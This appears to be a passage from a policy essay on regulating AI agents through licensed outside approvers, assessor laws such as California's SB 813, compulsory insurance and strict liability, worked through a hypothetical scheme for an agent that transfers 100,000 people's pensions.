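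How the government pays private regulators could determine whether they do any work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model a regulator that chooses whether to invest in good detection, and AI companies that see that choice before deciding how safe to be. In the model, a flat payment doesn't help if the government can't tell which regulators have invested, because not investing is cheaper. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, because companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so it catches nobody and earns nothing.

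In the model, the best scheme is to pay the regulator every time except when it misses something it should have caught. This result is for a simplified market, and the government needs some way to discover the misses, such as planting errors.

### Independent verification organisations

California has begun to set up licensing for outside assessors. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. An assessor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for removing assessors with conflicts of interest. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law.

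The law doesn't require any company to hire an assessor. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that met an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This compromise is sensible because full immunity would have made a lenient audit extremely valuable to companies.

BSA, the software industry's main trade group, opposed the bill. BSA (2026) argued that it was too early to create official assessors before deciding which uses of AI need them, and that the bill set no minimum experience or track record for assessors. It also expected companies to feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court. The point about track records is good, given how many UK firms approved promotions for products they didn't understand. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI, although a BSA member, called California's laws a step in the right direction. A companion law, AB 1405, creates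 a state register of AI auditors.

Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Large AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year | Signed 6 July 2026; most provisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| Virginia | Study of whether to create a framework for verification organisations | Passed in 2026 |
| US Congress | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with a licence for verification organisations | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
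| US Congress | FRONTIER Act, with independent audits | Proposed 23 July 2026 |

The Illinois law goes further than those of California and New York because it makes the audit compulsory (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives its start date. Virginia has only ordered a study (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) describes the federal discussion draft, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, by 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

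Assessors' independence is already a problem. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used credits that OpenAI had paid for to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation used $400,000 worth of computing, which few non-profits could afford unaided. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI companies still either test their own systems or choose who does, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors.

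Even a well-funded assessor may not know how to test what matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and adds that nobody can easily predict how people will use a system. This is a reason to approve agents for narrow tasks, because it is much easier to test whether an agent transfers a pension correctly than whether a general-purpose model is safe.

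### Compulsory insurance

Another proposal would require AI companies to buy insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would monitor them. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm overall only if their monitoring outweighs moral hazard. They can do this by charging riskier clients higher premiums, making clients pay the first part of each loss, and refusing to cover companies that don't meet safety conditions.

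Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes, which can cost more than a company owns and which founders tend to underestimate. He therefore prefers a narrow insurance requirement that would lead a few large developers to share a specialist insurer. By his analysis, insurers would do less to prevent routine harm to customers, such as bad pension transfers, so insurance would mainly compensate those customers. Trout works for an AI insurer, though it didn't fund the research.

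Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would prevent much harm. Cyber insurers had little data on attacks, so they relied on questionnaires and usually set premiums by a client's revenue or industry. A client that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also lack data on AI agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money wrongly, because companies rarely have to report such incidents.

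Many insurers don't want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Specialist policies exist but pay at most $25–50 million per client. Insurers particularly fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS wants governments to license verification organisations partly so that insurers can find out what they are covering.

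Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that doesn't have to compensate its victims has little to insure. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's policy advisers that insurance alone wouldn't make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

### A scheme for 100,000 pensions

Suppose an unlicensed developer offers an agent that combines people's old pensions and moves the money between funds. The agent has 100,000 customers with an average of £40,000 each, or £4 billion in total. Under present UK rules the developer would probably need its own licence, so Parliament would have to create the scheme described here. The numbers are illustrative.

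| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approver's permission | Specific to AI pension transfers; competent named staff; no shared ownership with the developer, no other role in its business and no commission |
| Tests before release | 30,000 cases with known answers and no serious error |
| Money limits for automatic moves | £10,000 per saver in 30 days; £5 million a day across every copy of the agent; listed funds only |
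| Per-action sign-off | Anything above £10,000 or to an unlisted fund; any loss of a guaranteed income; any exit charge above 1%; any saver within five years of retirement |
| Volume limit | 12 sign-offs per reviewer per day |
| Capital and insurance | £5 million of the approver's own money, then £20 million of insurance |
| Payment | A fixed fee from the developer, through the regulator, with 20% held back for two years |
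| Seeded checks | 240 planted transfers a year, of which reviewers must stop 80% |
| Reporting | Monthly figures on approvals, refusals, time per file and complaints; serious errors within a day |
| Change of model | All the tests again, then a limit of £500,000 a day for 20 working days |

Pension companies would enforce the scheme by refusing any instruction from the agent that lacked the approver's code. For small moves, the approver's computer would check the limits and issue the code automatically. For other moves, a reviewer would issue it after reading records sent directly by the old and new pension companies. The agent could not take cash out of a pension at all.

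Suppose the agent makes 600 automatic moves a day, averaging £4,000 each. That totals £2.4 million, so the £5 million limit leaves room for a busy day. Over 250 working days, the agent would make 150,000 moves. Passing 30,000 tests without a serious error would rule out an error rate much above 1 in 10,000, which still allows about 15 serious errors a year. The tests would have to include traps, such as a fraudulent fund whose name resembles a real fund's, and the approver would have to keep them secret so that the developer couldn't train the agent on them.

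Another 12,000 transfers a year need individual sign-off. Each takes 30 minutes to check, so a reviewer who spends six hours a day checking can do 12 a day, or 2,640 in a 220-day working year. Including the planted transfers, the approver needs five reviewers. Delay matters much less here than in share trading, because the transfer of a pension that will stay invested for 20 years can usually wait a week.

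If 1% of those 12,000 transfers are harmful, reviewers who catch 80% of them will let 24 through, and reviewers who catch 50% will let 60 through. The 80% pass mark is demanding, because reviewers in the recent experiments caught between 14% and 65% of errors. If the regulator finds that nobody can reach it, the agent shouldn't make these transfers, and a qualified adviser should handle them from the start.

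The insurance requirement follows from the money limit. If a hidden fault used the full £5 million daily limit for 40 working days and savers lost 10% of the money moved, they would lose £20 million. The approver would pay the first £5 million from its own funds, which would give it a reason to be careful. Savers would claim from the approver without proving that anyone was careless, and the approver could then recover the money from the developer. Trout finds that insurance works best when one party pays regardless of fault, as the approver would here. The policy should also pay savers if the approver has gone bankrupt. Cover of £20 million is roughly the bottom of the range that CSIS reports for specialist AI policies, so an approver might be able to buy it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* suggests setting premiums by how much independence an agent has, and the daily limit would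 be a simple measure of that.

The approver's yearly costs might be £400,000 for reviewers, £300,000 for testing, £400,000 for insurance, £500,000 as a return on its capital, and £100,000 for reporting and the planted transfers. The total would be £1.7 million, or £17 per saver, about 0.04% of the average pension.

The developer would pay this amount whether the approver accepted or refused its transfers. The regulator would choose the approver from a list for a three-year term, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. This gives up some of the price competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but the pre-2024 market shows that approvers also compete on leniency when clients choose them. The approver would lose part of the £340,000 held back each time the regulator found a harmful transfer that the approver should have stopped, much as Bova and colleagues recommend.

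Approval would lapse if the model, its instructions or its tools changed. The old version could keep working while the approver tested the new one. At £500,000 a day, the new version would make about 2,500 moves in its first 20 days, or 125 a day, and reviewers would check every one afterwards. The developer would need a contract that stops its supplier from changing the model without notice. Several small changes would count as one large one, because otherwise a developer could replace the whole agent a piece at a time.

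### Past failures and the pension scheme

The scheme deals best with failures caused by a lack of time or money. An approver with one employee couldn't sign 138,000 transfers, because pension companies would reject any code a reviewer issued after the first twelve in a day. Savers wouldn't have to depend on a firm with £130,000 of assets, as Independent Portfolio Managers' investors did. The scheme would also bar the approver from acting as trustee or director for the developer.

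The daily limit would also contain the damage from a fault like Knight's, provided that, unlike Knight's own limit, it actually blocks transfers. The regulator should therefore occasionally send an oversized test instruction to check that the pension company rejects it. A reviewer couldn't click past the block the way Citigroup's trader clicked past his warnings.

Dishonesty is harder to prevent. An approver, like Equity for Growth with its commissions, might know that the agent favours expensive funds and let it pass. The bans on commission and on choosing one's approver remove the most obvious reasons to stay silent. Planted transfers wouldn't reveal this kind of bias, because each transfer might look acceptable on its own. The regulator would have to compare thousands of savers' fees before and after their transfers.

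The LCF case shows a bigger gap in the scheme, because a pension developer could also get its own licence and drop its outside approver. The rules on testing, limits and planted transfers would have to cover licensed firms' own agents too. Otherwise the scheme would reward developers for getting whichever licence was easiest.

The scheme also doesn't rule out unforeseen harm from a series of permitted actions. Suppose the agent decides that one listed fund suits nearly everybody and moves £4,000 into it 24,000 times over 40 days. Every move is within the limits, but if the fund then falls by 10%, savers lose £9.6 million. A cap on how much may go into any single fund would reduce this risk, but somebody has to think of that cap. There will be other useful caps that nobody has thought of, and when harm results from a missing one, the insurance is more useful than the approver.

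### The reviewer as scapegoat

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. A reviewer who signs whatever an agent proposes could easily end up in this position, and a developer might even prefer a scheme that supplied someone to take the blame.

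The best protection is to give reviewers real control. They would have half an hour per transfer, records the agent didn't write, and the power to refuse without costing their employer a fee. For automatic moves, the approving firm would answer for the limits it set, and no individual would sign.

By the scheme's own estimate, good reviewers will also miss 24 harmful transfers a year. The law should treat these misses as losses for the approver's capital and insurance to cover, not as misconduct. A reviewer should face a personal penalty only for dishonesty or recklessness, as Huisamen did at LCF. Some unfairness would remain, because an employer could still blame whoever signed off on the transfer.

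### Too few approvers

Few firms may be willing to put up £5 million and find an insurer, so two or three approvers could end up handling most agents. The regulator might then be afraid to suspend one, and a mistake in one approver's tests would affect agents from many developers. Capping each approver's market share at 25% would require at least four approvers, which may be more than a small market can support.

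This risk is fairly tolerable for pensions, because if the regulator suspends an approver, the agent stops and everyone's savings stay where they are. Suspending the approver of an agent that pays rent or renews insulin prescriptions would be much more dangerous, and the regulator would need a public body ready to take over.

### Costs and exemptions

The cost of £17 per saver depends on the developer's size. Testing and reporting cost £400,000 however many customers the developer has, while the other costs grow with the money at risk. A developer with 5,000 customers would pay about £465,000, or £93 per saver. That developer would have a strong reason to redesign its product so that the agent only "suggests" a transfer and the saver clicks to accept, which might take it outside the scheme.

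Parliament could define the activity by who selects the transfer, so that a click wouldn't change whether the scheme applies, and could bar savers from waiving the scheme by declaring themselves sophisticated. Developers could also share the cost of the test cases. If ten of them split the £300,000, the small developer's cost would fall to £39 per saver. That is still more than twice what the large developer pays, and some useful small services would probably never start.

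### Licensing the developer or making it strictly liable

The FCA could instead license the developer directly. This puts the duty on the party that can fix the agent and saves the cost of a second firm. Direct licensing is probably better for a company that manages £4 billion of other people's savings. Such a company can afford a compliance department, and there seems little reason for a business of that size to rely on another firm's licence.

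But the FCA tests the firm for a licence, usually once, while the firm's agent may change every few months. The FCA would have to examine each new version itself or trust the developer's own tests. It could require a licensed developer to pay for an outside test after each change and to accept the same limits and planted transfers. The approver scheme would then mainly suit developers too small for a licence, perhaps those with fewer than 20,000 customers, who could share an approver's staff and test cases.

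Strict liability would be simpler still. The developer would pay for any harm its agent caused, even if the developer had been careful, and could decide for itself how much checking was worthwhile. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat the most advanced AI "like housing wild animals or blasting dynamite", for which American courts already impose strict liability. It acknowledges that liability stops deterring once the harm exceeds what a company and its insurer could pay, and proposes punitive damages to address this. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

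Liability alone does not protect pension savers well. A saver who learns at 67 that an agent gave up their guaranteed income when they were 45 may find that the developer closed 20 years ago. Even if the developer still exists, the saver would have to separate the loss caused by the agent's mistake from the effects of two decades of market movements. Strict liability is still worth having because it makes the insurance pay, but somebody also has to stop the worst transfers before they happen.
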